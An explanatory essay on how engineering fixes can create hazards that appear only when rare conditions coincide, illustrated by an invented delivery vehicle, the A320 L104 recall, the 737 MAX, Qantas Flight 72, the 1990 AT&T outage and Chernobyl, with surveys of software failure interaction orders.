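# Design fixes that create hazards under rare joint conditions

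## How a fix can fail only when rare conditions coincide

Engineers often change a design to meet one stated requirement, such as fewer false alarms or better protection against theft. Most of these fixes work and cause no trouble. Some also make a new failure possible, which can escape both testing and months of ordinary use because it occurs only when several conditions coincide. Accident researchers have argued about such failures since at least 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

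The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to one method of safety analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. By this definition, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind carries the gas away from the town.

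A joint condition is two or more circumstances, each harmless alone, that hold at the same time. A latent interaction is a failure that a fix makes possible but that appears only under a rare condition. Its interaction order is the number of conditions that must hold at once for it to occur.

### An invented delivery vehicle

In a hypothetical example, a small driverless delivery vehicle travels quiet streets at 5 metres per second. It has one camera and brakes for people it can see. It also stops whenever the camera loses the picture, which happens often, usually for a fraction of a second. Customers complain about the needless stops, so the engineers add a timer that makes the vehicle ignore any loss shorter than one second. The complaints end. Some weeks later, the picture drops out for 0.8 seconds just as a person steps out from behind a parked van 3.5 metres ahead. The vehicle could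 have stopped in 2.5 metres if it had braked immediately, but it would travel 4 metres before the picture returned, so it hits the person.

Three yes-or-no circumstances matter here, and they combine in eight ways.

| Fix in place? | Picture lost? | Person steps out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The vehicle drives on |
| No | No | Yes | The vehicle detects the person and brakes |
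| No | Yes | No | The vehicle stops needlessly |
| No | Yes | Yes | The vehicle stops because it has no picture, and misses the person |
| Yes | No | No | The vehicle drives on |
| Yes | No | Yes | The vehicle detects the person and brakes |
| Yes | Yes | No | The vehicle drives on, as the engineers wanted |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The vehicle drives on and hits the person |

Only the last combination harms anyone. Write F, L and P for the fix, the loss and the person, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the harm equals F × L × P, which is 1 only when all three are. The interaction order is three. (Once every vehicle carries the new software, F is always 1, and a tester has just two conditions left to bring together.)

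Comparing rows that differ only in the fix shows its effect. With a good picture, the fix changes nothing, whether or not anyone steps out. When the picture is lost, the fix removes a stop that is unnecessary if the street is empty but needed if a person is in the road. The software can't use the camera to tell these two situations apart during the loss, because the person was still behind the van when the picture was lost. The benefit and the harm therefore come from the same behaviour, and engineers who want the benefit without the harm need another sensor or a lower speed.

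Any two of the three circumstances are harmless together, so ordinary checks find no problem. When the engineers try the timer on an empty track, the needless stops disappear. When they put a dummy pedestrian in front of the new software with the camera working, the vehicle brakes. The old vehicle's records may even include camera dropouts with people nearby in which nobody was hurt. The probability of all three coinciding in service is covered later, with the limits of testing.

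The timer also delays the vehicle's response to every loss of picture by one second, although the engineers describe it as ignoring short losses. When a picture disappears, nobody can know whether it will be back in half a second or not at all, so the vehicle has to wait the full second before it stops for any loss.

Suppose the makers had a safety case for the original vehicle, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument could have rested on the claim that the vehicle always brakes when it cannot see. The timer makes that claim false for up to a second at a time. Unless somebody checks the argument for steps that relied on the old behaviour, the claim will remain in the safety case, along with its old evidence.

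The vehicle is very likely a learned system too, meaning that its behaviour comes partly from training on data and partly from written rules. Its makers would probably use recorded street scenes to train the part that recognises people. The timer is a written rule, so a reviewer can find it and read its limit. If the engineers had instead reduced the stops by training the vehicle to carry on through brief dropouts, no line of code would contain a limit, and the vehicle's tolerance for a missing picture might vary with the light or the street in ways nobody chose.

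### What it is easy to confuse with

Suppose the update had left the vehicle unable to recognize people at all, so that it ran into pedestrians in plain view. Engineers would call that an ordinary regression, because something that used to work now fails under everyday conditions, and rerunning the old tests exposes it. A latent interaction is, strictly speaking, also a regression, since the old vehicle would have stopped. But more conditions have to coincide before it causes a failure, so the old tests may not include the case.

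A single-component failure is different again, because one part stops doing its job and that may be enough to cause a collision, as when the brakes give out. Here the timer worked as specified, and the designers had planned for the camera losing its picture. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but accidents in complex systems often come from reliable parts interacting badly. A more reliable timer would not protect the person in the road.

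It is harder to tell a latent interaction from a known trade-off. The difference is what people knew when they decided. A pilot who breaks off a landing and climbs away avoids the danger on the runway ahead, but at a busy airport may come too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses of this kind. Once the airport's managers know about the problem, they can change the procedures or decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. The delivery engineers could likewise have written down the last row of the table, estimated how often it would come up and accepted it for stated reasons. The timer would then have been a trade-off, though perhaps a bad one.

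Other coincidences were already dangerous before the fix. If a person steps out one metre ahead of the vehicle, it will hit them with or without the timer, because it needs two and a half metres to stop. Blaming a fix for an accident therefore requires showing that the old design would have avoided it in the same circumstances.

### Three ways a fix creates one

A fix can let a false signal trigger a harmful action. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors on its legs detected touchdown. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. The false signals were expected, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Leveson and Thomas suggest this may be because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage, and its engineers had started it early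 to even out the load on the processor. If so, a sensible fix for one problem exposed the shutdown command to a signal that would otherwise have been harmless.

Their handbook describes a less serious case from the coast of Washington state, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices correctly detected that the cars were moving, but the movement didn't mean that someone was stealing them.

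A fix can also remove a protection. The delivery vehicle's needless stops were a nuisance, but they were also people's only protection during a dropout, and nobody had written that function down. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason describes cases in which operators disabled defences for goals that seemed sensible at the time. One was Chernobyl, where the plan for an electrical test required the emergency core cooling system to be off. That was a temporary change to a running plant, not a design fix, but it removed a protection in much the same way.

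Less obviously, a fix can remove something that was masking an old fault. Suppose the delivery vehicle's software has an error that builds up slowly as it drives and clears at every stop. Several needless stops an hour keep the error too small to matter, but without them it grows large enough to matter. The engineers will probably suspect the timer, which exposed the error but didn't create it.

A fix can also reject input that is sometimes correct. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after touchdown but are dangerous in the air, so the software refuses the pilot's command to deploy them unless there are signs that the aircraft has landed, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels skimmed over the water and these signs did not appear. The software rejected the pilots' correct command, and the aircraft ran off the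 end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, a soft touchdown and a crosswind together kept the weight switches on a Tupolev airliner from activating. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop faster. Because the reversers had not deployed, that power pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

Real changes, such as the Airbus A320 software change discussed more fully with the accident investigations, don't always fit just one of these descriptions. The delivery timer fits two, since it removes a protection and also discards a warning that is occasionally right. With the lander, the rental cars and the reversers, designers used something easy to measure as a substitute for what they cared about: a leg signal for a landing, movement for theft, and a spinning wheel for solid ground. The delivery engineers similarly treated a short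 loss as a harmless one. These substitutes are right nearly all the time, but they fail under the joint condition.

### Perrow's normal accidents and Reason's latent conditions

The best-known theory of accidents by coincidence came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whom investigators of the Three Mile Island accident asked for a paper in 1979. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes a normal accident as one where everybody tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that the system has too little slack to stop a failure from spreading. According to his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the Three Mile Island accident took four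 failures, including one in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone.

Perrow attributed accidents to interactions and explained why an accident can be rare yet expected over enough years. He doesn't explain how to recognise a dangerous design beforehand. Leveson and colleagues object that he defines complexity and coupling vaguely and rates whole industries instead of particular designs. He puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category despite their very good safety records. They quote a footnote in which Perrow concedes that he may have inferred complexity and coupling partly from how often accidents happened, which would make his argument circular. He also seems to assume that something must fail before an accident can happen, which wasn't true of the Mars lander.

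Reason's 1990 paper added time to the explanation by describing latent failures, which are decisions by designers or managers whose damage lies dormant until local triggers combine with them. Each cause of the resulting accident is "necessary but singly insufficient". He later preferred the term latent conditions. In *Good and bad reasons*, a history of his models, Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace this change to his work with the consultant John Wreathall. The new term suits the delivery timer better, because Reason (2000) says in *Human error* that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken "but they need not be".

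In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence is a slice, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. The model doesn't explain why they line up. Leveson objects that it assumes the slices are independent. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Swiss Cheese Model* page gives a related example from hospitals, in which a hurried technologist hangs an X-ray film backwards and a hurried surgeon doesn't notice, so hurry causes both errors. Reason replied that he never meant the model as a scientific theory of that sort, and Larouzee and Le Coze largely side with him. They also describe a 2005 survey of health professionals who used the model, most of whom took it to mean that "fixing a hole" makes the system safer. That is wrong for the delivery vehicle, though the picture naturally suggests it. Reason himself had warned in 1990 that elaborate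 defences make a system opaque to the people who run it.

Neither theory compares a system before and after a change, row by row. Perrow did see why some kind of comparison matters. He complains that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident. Those plants might have avoided an accident because they lacked some unrecognised condition C.

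## What accident investigations show

An investigator needs detailed records of a particular failure to find the kind of unrecognised condition that Perrow had in mind. Such records exist for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Qantas flight in 2008, the collapse of AT&T's long-distance network in 1990 and the Chernobyl reactor, and they are accumulating for an Airbus A320 that pitched down in 2025. Engineers had changed a design before the failures of the A320, the 737 MAX and the telephone network. The data filter on the Qantas aircraft and the control rods at Chernobyl were part of the original designs, so there was no earlier version that would have avoided the accident. But designers in all five cases met one requirement in a way that did harm only when other conditions coincided.

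### Airbus A320, October 2025

Pilots can lose control of an airliner by stalling it, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024), a catalogue for airlines, describes L104, a software standard the company developed to make loss of control less likely. L104 runs on the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch the nose up or down and roll the aircraft from side to side.

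The A320's computers normally block commands that would bring the aircraft close to a stall. After certain failures, they switch to alternate law, a simpler mode with fewer protections. According to *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, an article in Airbus' safety magazine, alternate law used to have no protection against pitching up too far. L104 added two limits that vary with altitude, one on the angle the nose can reach while the pilot holds the stick back and one on the angle the aircraft will keep once the pilot lets go. It also kept the normal protections available, perhaps less effectively, after a complete loss of the system that damps side-to-side swinging. The catalogue lists further additions, including a check for abnormally low airspeed at lift-off, so it isn't obvious to outsiders which part of L104 mattered in October 2025.

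On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Of the 124 people on board, 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These facts come from a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* adds that the airline told the regulator the cockpit showed a pitch fault in elevator aileron computer (ELAC) 2, the autopilot stayed on, and mechanics replaced the computer. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and likely occurred during a switch from one ELAC to the other.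 It remains unclear whether the switch helped to cause the movement or was the aircraft's response to it.

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated 28 November, reported that one version of the computer, ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran the L104 software. In the worst case, the resulting elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. According to Airbus, earlier software on the same hardware did not have this weakness, and neither did any software on another version, ELAC E. The suspected mechanism is a bit flip, in which one energetic particle strikes a chip and turns a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The alert gives no evidence that a particle struck this particular computer. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a flipped bit does no permanent damage to the chip.

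Regulators have used more cautious wording. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) on 8 July 2026 to replace its emergency order. The directive describes a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The NTSB's record uses the same phrase for the design of the software. The board's investigation was still open in late August 2026, and the board had published no finding on the cause.

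In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) offers what he calls a guess about how new software could make a computer more sensitive to radiation, even though particles strike hardware. He suspects that L104 added a function whose results the other channel did not cross-check, without enough protection in the software itself. Aircraft makers defend against bit flips mainly by having several computers do the same calculation, so that the healthy ones can outvote the corrupted one. Software can also protect the data. On the A380's landing gear, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it. If a new function had neither defence, an error from a single flipped bit could reach the elevators.

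Two days after the alert, Peter Ladkin, another safety specialist, posted *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025) to a mailing list. He wondered whether the L104 computers had more sensitive hardware, or whether L104 acted on some internal condition that the older software never checked. Different hardware now looks unlikely, because Airbus's remedy for some aircraft was to load the older software onto the same computers. The second possibility is compatible with Daniels's guess, but Airbus had published no further details by May 2026, when Daniels wrote, so outsiders could not test either idea.

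By Airbus's account, the failure needed both L104 and a particle strike in a vulnerable place. The alert covers older engine variants of the A320 family only if, besides L104, they have upturned wingtips (sharklets) or a function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus doesn't explain this restriction. The failure may also have depended on one of these features, or the restriction may only reflect which airframes a sudden elevator movement could overload.

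Nobody has published why the checks on L104 missed the weakness. Guidance existed, and Daniels lists documents from both European and American regulators on the effects of particle strikes. To find such a fault before service, testers would probably have to corrupt the computer's memory on purpose, at the right location and the right moment. Testing whether the new pitch limit works would not involve this. Airbus was already offering L104 in February 2024, twenty months before the incident. Daniels is surprised that an upset came so soon, and takes this as a sign that bit flips are fairly common but that most aircraft software handles them.

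The remedy was to go back to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* says around 6,000 aircraft were affected, and FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* says half the world's A320-family fleet was. The share was smaller in the US, where FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 registered aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each.

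Going back to L103+ removed both the suspected hazard and the new protection, so pilots of those aircraft again had no pitch limit in alternate law, though they still need one. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), a February leaflet, still offers the protection and reports that 20 per cent of the A320 family has it. EASA's 2026 directive keeps L104 off the affected configurations but lets airlines install later ELAC versions, which would allow a corrected one.

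### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the airflow, the engine housings produced lift ahead of its centre of gravity, which pushed the nose up. Certification rules require that pilots feel suitable resistance in the control column as they pull towards a stall, and in some manoeuvres the MAX's column felt too light. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

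The original version dealt only with steep turns at high speed. It acted when the plane had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the high acceleration that presses people into their seats during a tight turn. It could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the MAX also needed help near a stall at low speed. A slow approach to a stall involves hardly any extra acceleration, so the engineers dropped the acceleration requirement. They also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed.

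Each step made sense for the new requirement, but together they allowed a single false reading to cause a large movement of the tail. MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors on any given flight. In the original version, a sensor stuck at a high value would not have activated MCAS in an ordinary climb, because the acceleration was too low. After the change, a false high reading could activate it whenever the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off. Most flights spend some time with the flaps and autopilot in those settings soon after takeoff.

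The change lowered the interaction order. Boeing had included the acceleration condition to recognise steep turns, but it also protected the aircraft from a bad sensor. Boeing made the change before the MAX entered service in 2017, so passengers never flew with the original version, but Boeing had already assessed that version.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the motor that moved the tail and completed the flight. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. Their control column shook to warn of a stall as they took off, and the cockpit displays showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

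With the flaps up, MCAS could then push the nose down for more than nine seconds at a time. The pilots' manuals had not described the system. The captain could interrupt it with a switch on his control column, but it would start again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

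Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa. By then Boeing had told pilots to respond by cutting power to the tail motor, and the crew did. But the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from moving it back with the hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

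Boeing had considered that MCAS might move the tail when it shouldn't. It rated this failure "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) explains that this rating exempted MCAS from the more rigorous analysis required for worse failures. In September 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted tail movement without the faulty sensor that triggered it in the crash, so the test pilots never faced the shaking column and conflicting warnings while dealing with it.

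The bad sensor was a common cause, a single circumstance that makes several problems likely at once. It set off MCAS and also produced the alarms that made MCAS harder to recognise. If Boeing's analysts had treated the tail movement and the pilots' confusion as separate coincidences, they would have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together. News of the change also failed to reach the FAA group that decided what pilots had to learn. The group believed MCAS operated only at high speed when it agreed to leave the system out of the manuals.

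Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and shuts down if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### Qantas Flight 72, October 2008

Even when a computer compares several sensors, designers must choose what it does when they disagree. The Airbus A330 on Qantas Flight 72 had three units supplying angle-of-attack readings, and software to reject brief false ones. On 7 October 2008, between Singapore and Perth, the aircraft nevertheless pitched down twice within three minutes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011) found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

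The flight computers had to ignore a momentary false reading without missing a real approach to a stall. They compared readings from all three units but controlled the aircraft using the average of units 1 and 2. Because those two units' sensors sat on opposite sides of the nose, averaging their readings reduced the error from sideways slip. If either reading jumped away from the middle value of the three, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They permanently rejected a unit only if its reading stayed wrong for more than one second.

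Unit 1 began sending spikes, which were false readings that each lasted less than a second. The table shows how two spikes could get past the filter, using rounded angles and an invented duration for the first spike.

| Time since the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2° | 2° | 2°, the live average |
| 0 seconds | 50° | 2° | 2°, the stored average |
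| 0.5 seconds | 2° | 2° | 2°, still the stored average |
| 1.2 seconds | 50° | 2° | 26°, because the hold has ended and the live average includes the second spike |

The filter handled a single spike of any size, as well as a second spike that began and ended during the hold. But when the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers returned to live readings and accepted any new spike present at that moment. Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject unit 1. An angle of 26 degrees would mean a deep stall in an airliner, so two protective functions together commanded ten degrees of nose-down elevator.

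To fix this, the designers would have had to change what happened at the end of the hold, such as by checking the reading again before using it. A longer hold would only have changed the length of the dangerous gap between spikes. With a two-second hold, for example, that gap would have been two seconds.

The investigators determined that the unit sometimes sent one kind of data under the label of another. The false angle of about 50 degrees matched the bit pattern for the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 feet. They could not determine what started the mislabelling. They considered a particle strike, as Airbus later did for the A320, but had too little evidence to decide.

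Airbus's engineers included the filter because they expected spikes, but according to the Bureau, they had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. They had no warning from service experience either, because this was the only such pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours of the A330 and the closely related A340. The same type of unit is known to have failed in this way on only two other flights, in September 2006 and December 2008, and neither aircraft pitched down. Those flights are somewhat like the plants that Perrow wanted investigators to visit, because they had the same fault and filter but no accident.

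The filter was part of the A330's original design, though it did solve a problem the engineers had foreseen. After the accident, Airbus first told crews how to switch off a unit that behaved like this, and then rewrote the filter.

### AT&T's long-distance network, January 1990

The AT&T failure also depended on timing, but it involved a recent software change. In December 1989, AT&T updated the software in the 114 large switches that connected long-distance calls across the United States. When a switch had a fault, it stopped taking calls for a few seconds and reset itself. Under the old software, it then sent its neighbours a message that it was back. The update saved time by dropping this message. A recovering switch just started sending calls, and each neighbour treated the first call as a sign that it had recovered.

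When the neighbour received that first call message, it updated its record of which switches were working. If a second message from the same switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second, before the update was complete, a programming error caused the neighbour to overwrite some of its own data. Programmers later traced the error to a misplaced "break", an instruction to leave the current block of code. The neighbour detected the damage and reset itself too. Its backup processor ran the same software, so it couldn't take over for long.

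On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, an AT&T telephone switch in New York reset after a minor fault. When it came back, it sent calls to neighbouring switches in quick succession, and some of those switches failed because they received two messages too close together. They reset, recovered a few seconds later and sent out their own bursts of calls, which caused other switches to fail. For about nine hours, roughly half of the long-distance calls attempted on AT&T's network did not go through.

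Traffic mattered because heavier traffic made messages more likely to arrive close together. If messages from a recovering switch arrive at random, at an average rate of r per second, the chance that another follows within a hundredth of a second is 1 − e^(−0.01r). For illustration, that chance is about 1 per cent at one message a second and about 39 per cent at fifty a second. A recovering switch would probably do no damage during a quiet spell but would have many chances to on a busy afternoon.

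Multiplying the probability of a reset by the probability of closely spaced messages would have underestimated the danger. After the first failure, the two conditions were no longer independent, because every reset produced a recovering switch with calls to send. The network was tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, and the fast recovery AT&T wanted tightened the coupling.

AT&T had tested the software update, and the network ran on it for about a month without trouble. A test in which a switch recovered and then sent calls one at a time would have shown the improvement but not the error. The error occurred only when two messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other while the neighbouring switch was updating its record. Engineers ended the outage by reducing the number of messages between switches, which gave each switch time to finish updating its record, and then restored the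 old software.

### Chernobyl, April 1986

The control rods at Chernobyl were part of the original design rather than a later fix, but they show how meeting an everyday requirement can make an emergency one harder to meet. The RBMK reactor had uranium fuel in vertical channels through a stack of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, which helps the chain reaction, whereas the cooling water absorbs some of them. Operators reduced the power by lowering rods of boron carbide, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

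When a control rod came up, water could fill the space it left and keep absorbing neutrons. This would waste fuel and reduce the difference in neutron absorption between a raised rod and a lowered one. The designers therefore hung a length of graphite, called a displacer, beneath each absorber to keep most of the water out of the channel. This made the rods more effective in normal operation.

The displacer was 4.5 metres long and the core was 7 metres high. With the rod fully up, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When the rod started down, the absorber entered the top of the core and lowered the reactivity (how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow) there. But graphite replaced water at the bottom, which raised the reactivity. The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second, so the displacer took roughly three seconds to push out the lower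 column of water.

The effect was harmless as long as many rods were partly in the core and the reaction wasn't concentrated near the bottom. Neither condition held in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The operators were preparing the electrical test for which, as Reason noted, the emergency cooling system was off. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, partly because xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel. To bring it back up to 200 megawatts of heat, far below the 700 the test plan called for, they withdrew nearly all the rods. The rods left in the core were equivalent to about eight fully inserted ones, although the rules required at least 15.

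The cooling water was also close to boiling. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in this reactor more boiling increased the power, which caused more boiling. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button and the rods began to move down together. Three seconds later the instruments registered a rapid rise in power, and soon afterwards explosions destroyed the reactor.

In 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators. Its revised report, *INSAG-7* (1992), gave much more weight to the design of the control rods and the effect of boiling. The report left the exact trigger of the power surge uncertain, since falling water flow and boiling may have contributed before the rods moved. It is more certain that the shutdown raised reactivity than that it alone caused the accident.

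Physicists found in 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, that inserting the control rods could briefly increase reactivity. The reactor's chief designers told other plants and proposed changes, but Chernobyl still had the old rods in 1986. *INSAG-7* describes a widespread belief that the conditions for a dangerous effect would never occur. The operators had a rule about the minimum number of rods, but their instructions didn't explain that breaking it could make a shutdown cause a power surge.

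The designers knew that the positive effect of shutdown was a weakness, though no one had properly justified it as a trade-off. It was as hidden from the operators as any latent interaction. A risk assessor who asks only whether "the organisation" knew would miss this difference.

After the Chernobyl accident, engineers at the remaining RBMK plants first stopped operators from withdrawing control rods all the way, then redesigned the rods to remove the lower column of water. They also cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, raised the minimum number of rods in the core, and added fixed absorbers and richer fuel to weaken the effect of boiling.

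### The limits of case reports

An investigator knows which conditions coincided and can work back to the design decision that connected them, but the designer didn't know which conditions would coincide. Just 100 conditions that might matter can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The gap of 1.2 seconds on Flight 72 stands out in the final report because the investigators already had the recording of the flight. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how things had turned out. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

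This doesn't excuse every missed warning. The measurements at Ignalina and the Lion Air flight from Bali each involved the same mechanism as the fatal accident that followed. But judging how strong a warning was also requires knowing how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident, and accident investigators rarely collect that information.

Selection begins even earlier, because investigations usually begin after harm has occurred. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), issued in May under the same title as the ELAC directive, warns that repainting or repairing an A320-family rudder can add mass. Combined with a disconnected actuator, the added mass might lead to flutter, a vibration that could reduce control of the aircraft. Engineers found this by analysing the aircraft's stability, and the FAA names no accident. The case fits the pattern of a latent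 interaction, since a repair done for good reasons becomes dangerous with a second fault, but a collection of accident reports would leave it out.

Such collections also favour industries whose failures are publicly documented. Three of the five cases here come from aviation, largely because governments investigate its accidents independently and release the findings. The loss of the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, and the incidents involving self-driving cars are also known in detail because outsiders could examine them. When a latent interaction stops a production line or corrupts a company's records, the company may never release the explanation.

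The most important figure missing from the reports is the total number of fixes made, without which they can't show how often fixes cause accidents. Suppose a researcher reads 1,000 accident reports and finds that earlier fixes caused 300 of the accidents. That is 30 per cent of the accidents, but the chance that a fix causes an accident depends on how many fixes engineers made over the same period. If they made three million, the chance would be one in 10,000, and if they made 30,000, it would be one in 100.

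Flight 72 is unusual in that the relevant flight hours are roughly known, but one event in 28 million hours is not enough to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 5 million hours to one in 1.1 billion. Even that range is questionable, because nobody would have counted the hours for this flaw if the accident hadn't happened.

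The reports also omit the benefits of these fixes. The Qantas filter blocked other spikes on the same flight, and no one investigates a stall that a pitch limit prevented. Judging L104 fairly would require comparing the harm from its suspected weakness with the accidents its protections might prevent over the life of the fleet, and an investigation of one flight can't provide that comparison.

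## What surveys of many failures show

An accident report can show that three or four conditions coincided, but not whether failures usually need that many. To find out, researchers have collected hundreds of failures and counted the conditions behind each one. Others have sampled fixes and checked how many were faulty.

### How many conditions a failure needs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did much of the counting. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn (2001) examined 383 software-related recalls of medical devices, such as insulin pumps and cardiac monitors, from 1983 to 1997. Using only the short descriptions in a government database, they could identify the type of fault in 342 recalls, but the number of conditions that triggered the failure in only 109.

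One device let users set its carbon dioxide alarm above the upper limit without any warning, a failure that needed only one condition. A ventilator could fail under two conditions, when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three of the 109 failures needed more than two conditions. The most complicated needed four, in a pump that could fail when it had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed its time setting and the battery was charged.

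Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, did the same for 329 error reports from a large NASA scientific data management system that was still under development. Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, list both sets alongside counts for a web browser, a web server and network security software. They give running totals, so subtracting each total from the next gives the percentage of failures at each interaction order.

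| Software | One condition | Two | Three | Four to six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| NASA database | 68 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Web server | 42 | 28 | 19 | 11 |
| Web browser | 29 | 47 | 19 | 5 |
| Network security | 17 | 45 | 25 | 13 |

One or two conditions were enough to cause between 62 and 97 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010) calls this pattern the interaction rule, under which most failures need one or two conditions and progressively fewer need three or more. The table fits that wording only roughly, because in the browser and the network software more failures needed two conditions than one.

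The shares can differ even within one program. In their 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues mention an earlier study of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. In that study, tests of every pair of inputs found over 80 per cent of some kinds of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces.

Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, later added several more programs to the data, including the MySQL database, and still found no failure that needed more than six conditions. NIST has also reviewed over 3,000 reports of security weaknesses. More than 90 per cent of the buffer overflows among them, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, seemed to need only one condition, and the rest needed two or three.

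These counts include the conditions that trigger a software fault, but not the fault itself. By NIST's method, the delivery vehicle's collision has an order of two, because the timer is the fault. NIST's numbers are therefore one lower than an interaction order that includes the fix.

The number of conditions behind the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996 depends on what counts as a condition. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss as a one-condition failure, because a higher horizontal velocity than the earlier Ariane 4's was enough to trigger it. But the software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. If the move to a new rocket also counts as a condition, the loss was a two-condition failure.

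### Distributed systems

NIST's researchers mostly counted values that were present at the same time. Yuan and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, instead counted events in a sequence, such as a user's request or a computer dropping out. They randomly sampled 198 user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers.

A single event was enough to cause 23 per cent of the failures. Half needed two events, 17 per cent needed three and 10 per cent needed more. When a failure needed more than one event, their order mattered in 88 per cent of cases.

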